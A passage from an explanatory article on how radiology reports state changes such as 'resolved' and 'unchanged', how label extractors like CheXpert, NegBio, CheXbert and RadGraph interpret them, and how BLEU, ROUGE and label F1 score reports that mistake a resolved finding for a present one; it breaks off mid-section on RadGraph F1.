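# "Resolved", "unchanged" and "improved": statements of change in computer-generated radiology reports

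## What do "resolved", "unchanged" and "improved" say about today's scan?

In a radiology report, a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading medical images) writes down what a scan shows. *Radiology reporting* describes the report as a formal document that commits the radiologist to an official interpretation of one examination. One of the earliest surviving examples is a letter of May 1896 in which William J. Morton of New York told a colleague what an abdominal X-ray showed. The layout has since settled. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* suggests including details of the patient and the examination, the relevant clinical information, a body containing the findings, and a conclusion called the "impression".

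The College also wants radiologists to compare the scan with any relevant earlier ones. A shadow on the lung that has looked the same for five years usually means something different from one that appeared last week. Radiology Today recounts a lawsuit over a lung cancer that a radiologist had missed, in which the plaintiff's expert called the failure to compare two sets of chest films a "clear breach" of the standard of care. Comparison also saves work. *How to implement a radiologist led whole-body MRI screening program* cites a study of more than 1,000 abdominal scan reports in which checking earlier imaging would have made 4.1% of the recommendations for further imaging or intervention unnecessary.

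Radiologists describe today's scan partly by comparing it with a prior exam, meaning an earlier scan of the same patient or its report. Status-change statements, such as "resolved", "unchanged" and "interval improvement", describe a finding through this comparison. They also serve as shorthand. In *A European Society of Oncologic Imaging (ESOI) survey on the radiological assessment*, 47.9% of respondents would report findings unrelated to the cancer only if these had changed significantly, and would otherwise write a summary line such as "all the other findings are unchanged". A reader without the earlier report learns very little from that line about the current state, meaning which findings are present or absent today.

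A report generator is a model that writes a radiology report from one or more images. *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which one network turns the X-ray into numbers and a language model then writes the report piece by piece, based on those numbers and the text so far. Most generators receive only the current examination, but a longitudinal generator also receives a prior one, as an image, a report or both. Most of this research uses MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 227,835 chest X-ray reports from 63,478 patients, more than two thirds of whom had several examinations.

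To test a generator, researchers compare its text with the reference report, the one that a radiologist wrote for the same scan. An overlap metric, such as BLEU or ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that the two reports share. A label extractor, such as CheXpert or CheXbert, turns a report into a list of findings and marks each as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. A clinical metric, such as CheXbert F1, RadGraph F1, RadCliQ or GREEN, is meant to compare the medical content of the two reports. All of this software has to cope with sentences like this one:

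> The previously seen right pleural effusion has resolved.

The example sentence names a disease the patient does not have. A pleural effusion is fluid in the narrow space between the lung and the chest wall. On an upright chest X-ray, it whitens the bottom of the lung and blunts the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs. The example is typical because pleural effusion is the disease most often described as improved, as worsened and as stable in *CheXthought* (2026), a dataset of written reasoning about 50,312 chest X-rays.

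### The five classes of change

Researchers commonly sort status-change statements into five classes. Prakash, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CheXTemporal*, define each class by whether the finding is present on the earlier X-ray and on the current one, and the table follows their definitions. The example phrases come from Khanna, Dejl and colleagues (2023), in *RadGraph2*, a set of 800 chest X-ray reports in which doctors marked the words that express change. (An opacity is a white patch on the lung, "basilar" means at its base, and atelectasis is partial collapse of the lung.)

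| Class | Earlier state | Current state | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Absent | Present | "new left basilar opacity" |
| Worse | Present | Present, more severe | "pleural effusion has increased" |
| Stable | Present | Present, about the same | "bibasilar atelectasis persists" |
| Improved | Present | Present, less severe | "pleural effusion has diminished slightly" |
| Resolved | Present | Absent | "opacity has completely cleared" |

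Findings classed as new, worse, stable or improved are present on today's scan, and only resolved findings are absent. Assuming that every disease with a change word is present would therefore be wrong for every resolved one. That mistake is easy to overlook because resolution is rare. Patel and Liu (2026), in *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI*, had a language model label the observations in nearly 10,000 chest X-ray reports, and it marked 0.7% of the observations as resolved and 21.2% as stable.

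"Improved" normally means that the finding is still there, but it implies this less firmly than "resolved" implies that the finding is gone. A radiologist could write "the effusion has improved; in fact, it has gone" without contradiction, but not "the effusion has resolved; in fact, some remains". Linguists call the weaker kind of inference, which the writer can take back, an implicature. Readers infer from "improved" that some fluid remains because a radiologist who saw none would have written "resolved".

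The border between "resolved" and "improved" also depends on where normal begins. Erdağı (2026), in *Detecting temporal clinical change in sequential chest radiography reports*, tested language models on pairs of observations from successive reports. In one pair, the earlier report says "cardiomegaly is stable" (an enlarged heart), and six days later the heart size is "at the upper limits of normal". The reference label is "resolved", but the model answered "improved". That answer is understandable, because heart size varies continuously while the diagnosis of cardiomegaly depends on a cut-off. The same difficulty arises in the other direction, when a heart goes from "top-normal" to "top-normal to mildly enlarged". The reference label there is "new", and the model answered "worsened".

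The row for "stable" is simpler than real reports are. "Unchanged" means the earlier state persists, whatever it was. "Cardiomegaly is stable" names the disease, so the heart is enlarged today. "Heart size is unchanged" names only a dimension, so the heart may be enlarged or normal, and only the earlier report or a fresh look at the image can settle which. Khanna and colleagues' annotation manual contains a similar sentence about the outline of the heart and the middle of the chest, "Cardiomediastinal silhouette is unchanged", and links "unchanged" to "silhouette" rather than to a disease. The manual also contains a sentence that avoids the problem by giving the current state before the comparison: "The heart is top normal in size, though this is stable."

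"Stable" very often means that the scan is still normal. In *CheXthought*, the category "No Finding" is labelled stable 23,070 times, improved 70 times and worsened 139 times. Treating "stable" as "disease present" would be badly wrong for this category.

Radiologists can avoid the ambiguity by adding a word or two about the current state. *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication* (Horvat, Moraes and colleagues, 2026) describes how a 27-member panel, mostly radiologists and cancer doctors, agreed on standard wording for cancer scans, including wording for comparisons. One of the sample reports includes the phrase "Increased ascites, now moderate" (ascites is fluid in the abdomen). Because of the words "now moderate", a reader who has never seen the earlier scan can still tell how much fluid there is today.

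### What the sentence asserts and what it takes for granted

The table puts the earlier and current states side by side, but "resolved" conveys them in different ways. Linguists distinguish what a sentence asserts from what it presupposes, which is what the speaker takes for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists "stop" and "continue" among the verbs that carry presuppositions. Someone who writes that China has stopped stockpiling metals takes it for granted that China used to stockpile them. The standard test is to negate the sentence. "China has not stopped stockpiling metals" still presupposes that China used to stockpile them, but now asserts that it still does.

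"Resolve" behaves like "stop". "The effusion has not resolved" still implies that there was an effusion, and so does the question "Has the effusion resolved?" Only "The effusion has resolved" implies that the fluid is gone. Roberts and Simons (2023), in *Preconditions and Projection*, find this pattern in change-of-state verbs generally: under negation, the implication about the earlier state tends to survive, but not the one about the later state. They explain this by what the event requires. Jane cannot fall off a ladder unless she was on it, and fluid cannot resolve unless it was there. If they are right, the presupposition comes from the meaning rather than from one particular word, which would explain why "has cleared" and "has gone away" carry it too.

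In the running example, the verb "resolved" and the phrase "the previously seen right pleural effusion" both imply that the patient had an effusion before. Deleting "previously seen" leaves "The right pleural effusion has resolved", which still implies this.

Either part can be false while the other is true. If the patient had an effusion last week and still has it, the sentence is right about the past but wrong about today, and a doctor who relies on it might leave the fluid untreated. If the patient never had an effusion and the right side is clear today, only the history is wrong. This second error probably does less immediate harm, but it adds an illness the patient never had to their record, and nobody can catch it by looking at today's image.

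Readers are also unlikely to question the history. Listeners routinely adjust what they believe to fit what a speaker takes for granted, which linguists call accommodation. A doctor who reads that an effusion has resolved will normally conclude that the patient had one.

Philosophers disagree about how to classify a sentence whose presupposition fails. Bertrand Russell held that "The King of France is bald" is false, since France has no king. P. F. Strawson held that it is neither true nor false. Robert Stalnaker shifted the question from sentences to what speakers take to be common ground. The dispute makes little difference to judging a radiology report if graders mark the current state and the history separately. It matters more if they give one verdict per sentence, because they must then decide how to score "The effusion has resolved" for a patient whose lungs were always clear.

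A report generator that receives only today's image has evidence for the asserted part, that there is no fluid now, but none for the presupposed part, that there was an effusion before. If it writes the sentence anyway, it invents the comparison, even if the patient did have an effusion last week.

"New" works differently from "resolved" when negated. "There is a new effusion" implies that fluid is present now and was absent before, but "There is no new effusion" does not imply that it was absent before, because the patient may have an old effusion.

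### Phrases that are easy to misread

Anyone who labels reports has to decide what the awkward phrases mean, and researchers write instructions for doing so. Patel and Liu's are among the most detailed. They wrote them for the language model that labelled their reports, about 20,000 from brain MRI and chest X-rays. Their first principle is to label what is written in the report, not what is clinically likely, so a finding that goes unmentioned, for example, does not count as resolved. *STRIVE* (2026), a system that writes reports on serial chest X-rays, uses a shorter list of rules, which agrees with Patel and Liu's on "resolving", "cleared", "no longer seen" and "no new". The table applies Patel and Liu's rules.

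| Phrase | Class | Is the finding on today's scan? |
|---|---|---|
| "is resolving", "is clearing" | Improved | Yes |
| "has nearly resolved" | Improved | Yes |
| "has cleared", "is no longer seen" | Resolved | No |
| "has not resolved" | Stable | Yes |
| "no new opacity" | Stable | No new one; old ones may remain |
| "degenerative changes" | None | Yes |

Small differences in wording indicate whether a finding is still present. An opacity that is "clearing" is still on the scan, unlike one that has "cleared". Khanna and colleagues' manual marks "resolved" as an improvement in "Left basilar opacity has nearly resolved" because "nearly" precedes it. A keyword search cannot make that distinction, and it can also make the opposite error. One of Erdağı's fallback rules for deriving reference labels looks for words of change in a comparison field and labels "resolved" as improved, along with "decreased"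 and "smaller". Where this rule applies, a finding that has gone gets a label that normally means it is still there.

"No longer seen" is the least certain entry in the table. Taken literally, it describes what the radiologist can see, and a small effusion can spread out and become hard to see when the patient is X-rayed lying down. Patel and Liu treat "no longer seen" as resolved but "now not discretely visualized" as improved. That distinction is defensible, but it relies heavily on a difference that the radiologist may not have intended.

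"Has not resolved" gets the label "stable", but the phrase implies only that the effusion is still present. It could be smaller or larger than before. "No improvement" gets the same label, though it could describe a patient who is getting worse. The label doesn't cause an error about the current state, since the finding is present in every case.

"No new opacity" is more misleading, because it looks so much like "no opacity". "No opacity" means the lungs have none now, while "no new opacity" excludes only those that have appeared since the prior exam, so it is also true of a patient with three old ones. Patel and Liu's rules distinguish the two kinds of phrase, treating "no hemorrhage" as making no statement about change and "no new hemorrhage" as stable. In the first table, though, "stable" meant that a finding was present on both exams, and here it can cover a finding that was absent from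 both. Anyone using these labels to work out whether a finding is present now has to know which sense applies.

*Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) points out that the same description can mean improvement for one finding and deterioration for another. An increased effusion is a deterioration, whereas increased aeration, meaning more air in the lung, is usually an improvement. A finding can also be both new and unchanged if the radiologist compares it with two earlier scans. For "new since the prior MRI but unchanged since the recent CT", Patel and Liu go by the most recent scan and choose "stable".

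Some change words don't compare today's scan with an earlier one. "Degenerative changes of the spine" is a fixed expression for wear in the bones and joints, and a radiologist can use it about a patient's first X-ray. Under Patel and Liu's general rule, a change word in the name of a disease, such as "progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy", a brain infection, does not count as a statement of change. They also don't count "enlarged ventricles" when nothing in the text refers to an earlier scan, since "enlarged" then means larger than normal, not larger than on the last scan.

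## How do label extractors read a sentence saying that a finding has resolved?

Label extractors treat such sentences differently, and researchers have only partly documented how. In one published example, CheXpert marks a pneumonia that has "completely resolved" as present, while its successor CheXbert marks it as absent. RadGraph and RadGraph2 tag individual words rather than whole reports, and the papers that introduced them do not specify which tag the name of a resolved disease should get. Large language models can follow an explicit instruction that "resolved" means absent, but the main tests so far have measured something slightly different.

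### CheXpert's three stages

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) wrote the *CheXpert* labeler so they could train image classifiers on 224,316 chest X-rays without asking radiologists to label each one. It covers 14 categories: twelve abnormalities, such as pleural effusion and pneumonia, plus "Support Devices" (such as tubes and catheters) and "No Finding". The labeler applies rules in three stages to a sentence such as the running example, "The previously seen right pleural effusion has resolved."

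The labeler first searches the impression for phrases on a long list that radiologists drew up. Here it finds "pleural effusion" and records one mention in that category.

It then classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain by checking it against patterns for uncertainty, then negation, then uncertainty again. The order matters for phrases like "cannot exclude pneumothorax". A negation pattern built around "exclude" would wrongly mark the pneumothorax as absent, so an earlier pattern for "cannot exclude" marks it as uncertain first. A mention that matches no pattern counts as positive, which is a reasonable default because a radiologist who writes "moderate bilateral effusions" means that they are there. But the running example contains no "no", "without" or "may represent", so the effusion is classified as positive unless the negation set has a pattern for "has resolved".

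Finally, the labeler combines the mentions into one label per category. A single positive mention makes the report positive for that category. If there are no positive mentions, a single uncertain one makes it uncertain. The label is negative only if every mention is negative, and blank if there are no mentions. This rule gives the right result for a report that describes an effusion on the right and none on the left. But if the labeler misclassifies a sentence about a resolved effusion as positive, the radiologist can't correct the label by adding "There is no pleural effusion today". Even if the labeler classifies that mention correctly, the report stays positive for effusion. A normal scan would also lose its "No Finding" label, which requires that no abnormality is positive or uncertain.

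None of the examples that Irvin and colleagues give for their patterns contains "resolved", "resolution of" or "cleared". The trace above therefore shows what the published rules imply for a phrase that no pattern covers. CheXpert may still label some resolved findings correctly, since a single extra pattern would change the result for a particular wording.

### How NegBio decides what is negated

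CheXpert's patterns build on *NegBio* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2017). The standard tool before it, NegEx, searched for a negating word and treated the nearby words as negated. An early version covered only five words, so it did not reach "pleural effusion" in "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion". Extending the range to the end of the sentence made NegEx negate too much. In a note describing a patient as "not terribly cooperative" and "difficult to keep focused", it negated both descriptions.

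NegBio uses grammar instead of distance. A parser first turns the sentence into a graph, in which each word is a point and each grammatical relation is a labelled arrow between two words. A pattern then specifies a word and a relation. In "Lungs are clear of acute infiltrates or pleural effusion", the parser attaches "effusion" to "clear" through "of", and this pattern matches it:

`{} <nmod:of {lemma:/clear/}`

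RadText's *Negation Detection*, the documentation of a software package that uses NegBio, explains the notation. Empty braces match any word, "<" means that this word depends on the one to its right, and the lemma is the dictionary form of a word. So the pattern negates any finding that depends on "clear" through "of", however far away it is.

This makes the method insensitive to distance but sensitive to how the radiologist builds the sentence. Take three ways of reporting that an effusion has gone:

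- "The effusion has cleared" contains the right word, because the dictionary form of "cleared" is "clear". But "effusion" is now the subject of the verb, so the relation is wrong and the pattern doesn't match.
- "Resolution of the effusion" has the right relation and the wrong word.
- "The effusion has resolved" has neither.

Each of these sentences would need its own pattern. Peng and colleagues print only a few patterns in the paper and put the complete set in their source code, so the paper does not show how NegBio handles any of these sentences.

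The missing patterns are easy to add, but they can introduce new errors. A pattern that negates any finding said to have "resolved" would also match "the effusion has not resolved" and "the effusion has nearly resolved", in which fluid is still present. The extractor would then miss disease, which is usually a worse error than a false alarm. To prevent this, the programmer would have to catch those phrases first, as CheXpert does with "cannot exclude". Peng and colleagues report that NegBio's rules missed a similar construction, the double negative in "Findings cannot exclude increasing pleural effusions".

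They also found that the parser made mistakes on the verbless phrases that radiologists often write. "Interval resolution of right effusion" is one such phrase. When the parser attaches a word to the wrong neighbour, even a well-designed pattern fails.

On 900 chest X-ray reports, 94.4% of the findings that NegBio left as positive were correct, compared with 82.8% for NegEx, and both tools found about 95% of the true positives. But the evaluation covers negation and uncertainty in general and has no separate figure for statements of change.

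### The documented misreadings

Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *CheXbert*, replaced the rules with a trained model. They started from BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, and gave it 14 outputs, one per category. They first trained it to reproduce the labels that CheXpert's rules assigned to 190,460 reports, so this step needed no manual labelling. Then they trained it further on 1,000 reports that radiologists had labelled by hand. They enlarged this small set by machine-translating the reports into German and back, which produced reworded copies.

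Their appendix lists reports from MIMIC-CXR on which CheXbert agreed with the radiologists' label and CheXpert did not. Several turn on a comparison with an earlier scan. (A PICC line is a long, thin catheter that runs from a vein in the arm to the large veins near the heart.)

| Wording in the report | Category | CheXpert | CheXbert |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pneumonia is completely resolved" | Pneumonia | Positive | Negative |
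| "Interval removal of PICC lines" | Support Devices | Positive | Negative |
| "mediastinal and hilar contours are unchanged" | Enlarged Cardiomediastinum | Negative | Uncertain |
| "Unchanged size and aspect of the cardiac silhouette" | Cardiomegaly | Positive | Uncertain |
| "slightly larger but still within normal range" | Cardiomegaly | Positive | Negative |

The pneumonia case is the closest documented parallel to the running example. The report mentions pneumonia twice, first as completely resolved and again near the end, in "No acute pneumonia". The second mention is an ordinary negation, so the positive label almost certainly comes from the first. The labeler would have marked that mention positive by default, and a single positive mention takes priority when the labeler combines mentions.

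This example is weaker evidence about CheXbert. Smit and colleagues attribute the correct label to the phrase "completely resolved", but CheXbert gives one label for the whole text, and "No acute pneumonia" could have been enough to produce it. A cleaner test would delete "No acute pneumonia" and run the model again.

The PICC line example shows the same problem with a device instead of a disease. "Removal" implies that the patient had a line and no longer has one, just as "resolved" does for an effusion. CheXpert's patterns matched "PICC lines" but missed the negation in "removal".

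CheXpert makes opposite mistakes on the two "unchanged" cases. It marks one outline as normal and the other as enlarged, when the text supports neither conclusion. Both should count as uncertain, as Irvin and colleagues intended. Their paper gives "heart size is stable" as an example of an uncertain statement, but CheXpert's patterns evidently did not cover these other wordings.

"Uncertain" is an awkward label for such sentences because it covers both diagnoses the radiologist doubts and diagnoses the radiologist is sure of but stated only in the earlier report. Anyone who trains an image classifier on the labels has to decide how to treat it. Counting every uncertain label as positive would teach the classifier that many stable, normal hearts are enlarged. When Irvin and colleagues compared several options for cardiomegaly, keeping "uncertain" as a separate class gave the best result, 0.854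 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counting it as positive gave 0.832. The confidence intervals overlap a good deal, so this is only weak evidence for keeping a separate class.

Smit and colleagues also tested an intermediate model trained on CheXpert's labels but not the radiologists'. It sometimes did better than CheXpert. For example, in "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture", CheXpert marked the fracture as present, while the model correctly marked it as absent. But the model made the same mistake as CheXpert on every case in the table. A model trained on a rule-based labeler's output can fill accidental gaps in the rules, but apparently does not learn what "resolved" means if the labels get it wrong.

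The radiologists' labels presumably explain the difference, but they can't have included many examples that teach a model how to label a resolved finding. One of the hand-labelled reports does contain "right perihilar opacity appears resolved". But the same report describes a "persistent dense retrocardiac opacity", so the correct label for lung opacity would be positive anyway, and a model could ignore the word "resolved" and still label the report correctly.

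Smit and colleagues chose the cases in their appendix to show where CheXbert improves on the other two models. The cases prove that CheXpert makes these errors, but they don't show how often CheXpert or CheXbert makes them.

### Why the average scores say little about "resolved"

The overall scores look reassuring. On 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, CheXpert scored 0.743, CheXbert 0.798 and a radiologist 0.805. The measure is F1, which combines two things: how many of the labels that a tool assigns are correct, and how many of the correct labels it finds. With TP for correct detections, FP for false alarms and FN for misses, it is

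F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Smit and colleagues computed F1 separately for positive, negative and uncertain labels, took an average weighted by how common each label was, and then averaged over the 14 categories. CheXbert scored only 0.007 below the radiologist, so it may seem to need little improvement.

An average over thousands of labels can hide total failure on a rare phrase. Suppose an effusion is present in 300 reports of a test set and absent in 200, and in five of those 200 the radiologist wrote that it had resolved. An extractor marks those five as positive and gets everything else right. It has misread every resolved effusion in the set, yet its F1 is 600/605, or 0.992, for positive labels and 390/395, or 0.987, for negative ones, which gives a weighted average of 0.990 for effusion. If the other 13 categories are perfect, the overall score falls from 1 to 0.9993. The 95% confidence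 interval around CheXbert's actual score runs from 0.775 to 0.816, so a difference that small would be undetectable.

Five in 500 is a realistic proportion, given that Patel and Liu's language model marked only 0.7% of chest X-ray observations as resolved.

The scores for individual categories are more informative. CheXbert's F1 for pneumonia was 0.151 higher than CheXpert's, the largest gain of any category. For pleural effusion the gain was 0.014, with an interval that includes zero, so the scores don't show that CheXbert is better at effusions in general. CheXpert was already good at recognizing the common ways of writing that there is no effusion. On their own 1,000 test reports, Irvin and colleagues had measured its F1 for detecting negated effusions at 0.971, compared with 0.750 for negated pneumonia and 0.720 for negated support devices. Wording may partly explain the low score for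 devices, since radiologists have more reason to note that a device has been removed than to deny one the patient never had.

CheXbert assigned 131 more labels correctly than CheXpert, out of roughly 9,600 (14 for each of the 687 reports). Of the net gain, 45 were negative labels and 46 were uncertain ones, the categories where resolved diseases and unchanged outlines belong. Nobody has published a count of how many of these involved a comparison with an earlier scan. Such a count would take little work and matters for any score that researchers compute from these labels.

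### Tags for single words

*RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) labels individual words instead of giving a single verdict per report. Radiologists marked up 500 reports word by word, and a model trained on these tagged 220,763 more from MIMIC-CXR. Each tagged word is either anatomy ("lung") or an observation ("effusion"), and each observation is "definitely present", "uncertain" or "definitely absent". Arrows between words show, for instance, that an observation is located at a body part or that one word modifies another. In "no evidence of pneumothorax", the word "pneumothorax" would be tagged "definitely absent".

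RadGraph tags each mention separately, so a mistake on "pneumonia is completely resolved" would not erase a correct tag on "No acute pneumonia". But it has no separate category for words of change. It treats "increased" as an observation, and presumably "resolved" too. An annotator could therefore tag the running example in two ways. They could mark "effusion" as definitely absent, which gives today's state correctly, or they could mark both "effusion" and "resolved" as definitely present, with an arrow from "resolved" to "effusion". A human reader could recover the meaning from the second version, but a program that only collects the findings tagged as present would list an effusion that has gone.

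Jain and colleagues give no example that settles which is right. The problem is also not among the five kinds of disagreement they describe between their radiologists, which include the direction of arrows and whether "pleural" in "pleural tube" is anatomy. The model's F1 for "definitely absent" was high, at 0.952 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.910 on reports from Stanford, but the earlier caution about averages applies here too.

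RadGraph2 adds eight tags for change. Four mark a condition that appears, worsens, improves or resolves; three mark a device that appears, moves or disappears; and one marks no change. In "opacity has completely cleared", "cleared" gets the tag for resolution, and an arrow links it to "opacity". In "The nasogastric tube has been removed", "removed" gets the tag for a device that has disappeared. In principle, this fixes the gap that the PICC line example exposed.

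It still does not settle how to tag "opacity". The annotators were told to use the change tags only for words that express change, so "opacity" remains an observation and needs one of the three old tags. Khanna and colleagues do not specify which, and their worked examples of resolution give only the tag for "resolved" and the arrow. The annotators corrected existing RadGraph annotations for 600 of the 800 reports and the RadGraph model's output for the other 200, and in both cases they were told to concentrate on change and alter little else. "Opacity" therefore probably kept whatever tag it already had.

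The safest way to use RadGraph2 is to follow the arrow. If a word with the resolution tag modifies a finding, the program should count the finding as absent today, whatever its own tag is. That depends on the model recognising resolution in the first place, and it has very few examples to learn from:

| Tag | Training | Validation | MIMIC-CXR test | Stanford test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 814 | 102 | 99 | 69 |
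| Condition worse | 186 | 35 | 14 | 17 |
| Condition improved | 139 | 18 | 17 | 5 |
| Condition new | 70 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Condition resolved | 23 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Device removed | 44 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| All tagged words | 16,913 | 2,260 | 2,783 | 1,501 |

The two test sets together contain only one example of resolution, so a model's accuracy on it can only be 0% or 100%, and neither result would be meaningful. Khanna and colleagues arranged the tags in a hierarchy and found that a flatter hierarchy tended to work slightly better than a deeper one. They attribute this to rare tags such as resolution, which add noise in training.

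On the tags that the two datasets share, the best RadGraph2 model did about as well as the original on MIMIC-CXR, with an F1 of 0.943 against 0.940. However, F1 for "definitely absent" fell from 0.952 to 0.813, while "definitely present" and "uncertain" improved. On the Stanford reports, F1 for "definitely absent" fell from 0.910 to 0.823. Khanna and colleagues offer no explanation. "Definitely absent" is the tag that matters most for knowing whether a disease has gone, so it would be unwise to assume that the newer model is better for that purpose.

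### Language models as extractors

A researcher who uses a large language model to extract labels can define "resolved" in the prompt. *Interpreting Chest X-rays Like a Radiologist* (2025) includes a prompt that gives the model a report and the name of a finding, and asks whether the finding is present or absent. The prompt lists "resolved", "cleared" and "removed" among the words that mean "absolutely absent", while "no change" and "remains unchanged" mean "absolutely present". The model has to write a short analysis before it answers. Under these definitions, both the effusion and the PICC line in the running example are absent.

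Like CheXpert, the prompt by default counts a finding as present if it appears in a plain statement with none of the listed words. It also has some of the weaknesses of a word list. "Nearly resolved" contains "resolved", and the model has to infer that the list shouldn't apply. "Healed" is on the list for absent, although a healed rib fracture can still be visible on an X-ray, and an example in the CheXpert paper counts "old right rib fractures" as positive. "Remains unchanged" is on the list for present, even though it may describe the size of a normal heart.

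*CLEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating reports, deals with the last point by giving its expert annotators five options instead of two. "The cardiac contours are stable" is "neutral", meaning that the report does not clearly indicate presence or absence. "Heart size is normal though increased" is "likely absent", since a heart can grow without being too big. Two extractors with different conventions can label these sentences differently without either making an error, so anyone comparing tools has to fix the convention first.

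Erdağı ran the broadest direct test of how well language models classify change, comparing seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same 1,500 pairs of successive observations. Each model assigned every pair to one of the five classes of change, using five different prompts. One prompt gave only the instruction, another added five worked examples, and a third listed questions to check before answering, such as whether the finding was present before and is absent now. The fourth supplied a timeline of the patient's earlier observations, and the fifth supplied a graph of how those observations related in time.

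GPT-4.1 with the worked examples scored highest, with 83.7% of answers correct. Always answering "stable" would have scored about 32%. GPT-4.1 was weak on new findings, identifying only 54% of them. It was already an old model when the study appeared in September 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

The 83.7% figure does not measure a language model's accuracy on ordinary reports, because the models received a summary of fields that annotators had filled in instead of the reports themselves. One field recorded whether the finding was new, stable, improved or worse. Erdağı derived the reference answers from the same fields, so for many pairs the prompt already contained something close to the answer. The task would probably be harder on raw text.

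The other reason is specific to "resolved", which was the reference answer for 402 of the 1,500 pairs (27%), far more often than it appears in ordinary reports. Most of that difference probably comes from Erdağı's rules, which assign "resolved" when a finding goes from positive in one report to negative in the next. "Left pneumothorax" followed by "no pneumothorax" therefore qualifies, although neither report contains the word. When the later report does use "resolved" in a comparison, the fallback rule described earlier can change the reference answer to "improved". The test therefore measures whether a model can detect that a disease has disappeared between two reports. A model could have this useful ability and still misread "the effusion has resolved" in a single report.

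*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) has the best recent comparison of rules with a trained model. The researchers wanted to flag disagreements between a report and an image classifier's scores, such as a high effusion score alongside a report of no effusion. They fine-tuned a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on 1,816 examples and compared it with a program that looks for disease names and for negating or hedging words within 50 characters of them. Both received the same reports and scores, so any difference in results had to come from how they processed those inputs.

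Cheng and colleagues took two reports, one that affirms a finding and one that doesn't, and two sets of scores, one high and one low for that finding. Pairing each report with each set gives four cases, two consistent and two inconsistent. A checker that ignores either the report or the scores can get only half of the cases right.

| | Language model | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Single cases correct, main test | 98.5% | 80.5% |
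| All four cases correct, main test | 94.4% | 56.5% |
| Single cases correct, second test | 93.4% | 75.3% |
| All four cases correct, second test | 81.4% | 47.0% |

The main test used only reports on which two automatic labelers agreed, and the second test dropped that condition. Without fine-tuning, the same language model scored 52.7% on the main test, barely better than chance, because it flagged nearly everything. So the advantage came from fine-tuning, and a small language model may be a poor extractor without it.

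The rules were about as good as the model when a high score was paired with a report that denied the finding or didn't mention it (98.2% against 97.4%). When a high score was paired with a hedged statement, which is harder to interpret, the rules got 64.7% right and the model 98.0%. This fits the history of NegEx and NegBio, in which simple negation is mostly solved and the remaining errors are in less standard phrases. Statements of change are also less standard phrases, but Cheng and colleagues did not test them separately.

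Cheng and colleagues' result may not carry over to "resolved", because they trained and graded the language model on the output of another rule-based labeler rather than on radiologists' labels. That labeler was more careful than the one in the comparison, but if it treats a resolved effusion as present, the model learns to do the same and is graded as correct. Smit and colleagues' intermediate model showed this risk in 2020, when it learned from CheXpert's labels and marked the resolved pneumonia as present.

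## What score does a report get when it confuses resolved with present?

A report that confuses resolved with present often scores higher than one that is right about today's scan. Overlap metrics give a nearly perfect score to a sentence that differs from the reference by a single word, even if that word reverses the meaning. Clinical metrics may or may not penalize the error, depending on how their underlying software handles "resolved".

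Suppose a radiologist wrote the reference sentence below, and two generators described the same X-ray:

- Reference: "The right pleural effusion has resolved."
- Candidate A: "The right pleural effusion has increased."
- Candidate B: "No pleural effusion."

The patient has no fluid today, so A is badly wrong. B is right about the current state and only leaves out the history.

### Scores that count shared words

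BLEU-1 starts from the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference. On its own, that share would give full marks to a one-word report reading "effusion", so BLEU multiplies it by a brevity penalty (BP). If the candidate has c words and the reference has r, then

BLEU-1 = BP × (matching words / c)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

If we ignore capitals and punctuation, five of A's six words match the reference, so A scores 5/6, or 0.83. Two of B's three words match, "pleural" and "effusion". B is half as long as the reference, so its 2/3 is multiplied by a penalty of e^(−1), or 0.37, which gives about 0.25. Researchers usually add up the lengths over a whole test set before they apply the penalty, which lowers it for a single short sentence. Even with no penalty, B would score 0.67, still less than A.

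ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, the usual balanced version of the score is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (c + r)

This gives A 10/12, or 0.83, and B 4/9, or 0.44.

BERTScore can match words that aren't identical. It uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. This method gives credit for synonyms, but it is probably much worse at penalizing opposites, because words like "resolved" and "increased" appear in almost the same contexts and language models tend to represent such words similarly.

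None of these scores gives extra weight to the words the diagnosis depends on. *RadSight* (2026) rejects BLEU and ROUGE because they treat a negating word like any other.

### Label F1

To compute CheXbert F1, researchers run the label extractor on both the candidate and reference reports, treat the reference's labels as correct, and apply the same F1 formula as before, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). A finding that is positive only in the candidate is a false positive (FP), and one that is positive only in the reference is a false negative (FN).

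Extractors differ on whether a resolved effusion is present, and the result for both candidates depends on that reading:

| How the extractor reads the reference | A: "has increased" | B: "No pleural effusion" |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion present (wrong) | True positive | False negative |
| Effusion absent (right) | False positive | True negative |

The wrong reading rewards A and penalises B. The right reading penalises A instead, while B avoids a penalty but gains little else, because true negatives don't appear in the formula.

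The misreading is hardest to notice when it affects both reports. Suppose a third candidate reproduces the reference word for word. An extractor that takes "resolved" to mean present finds an effusion in both texts and records a true positive. The candidate deserves credit for matching the reference, but the score includes a correctly detected effusion in a patient who has none. Because the two sets of labels agree, someone would have to read the reports to find the error.

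Even with a perfect extractor, label F1 would miss some errors. As *STRIVE* points out, it measures whether a finding is present and ignores the direction of change. If an effusion has increased in the reference report but decreased in the candidate, it counts as a true positive.

### RadGraph F1

RadGraph F1 compares the tagged words and the arrows between them. A common version computes one F1 for words and another for arrows and averages the two:

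F1 = 2 × matches / (items in candidate + items in reference)

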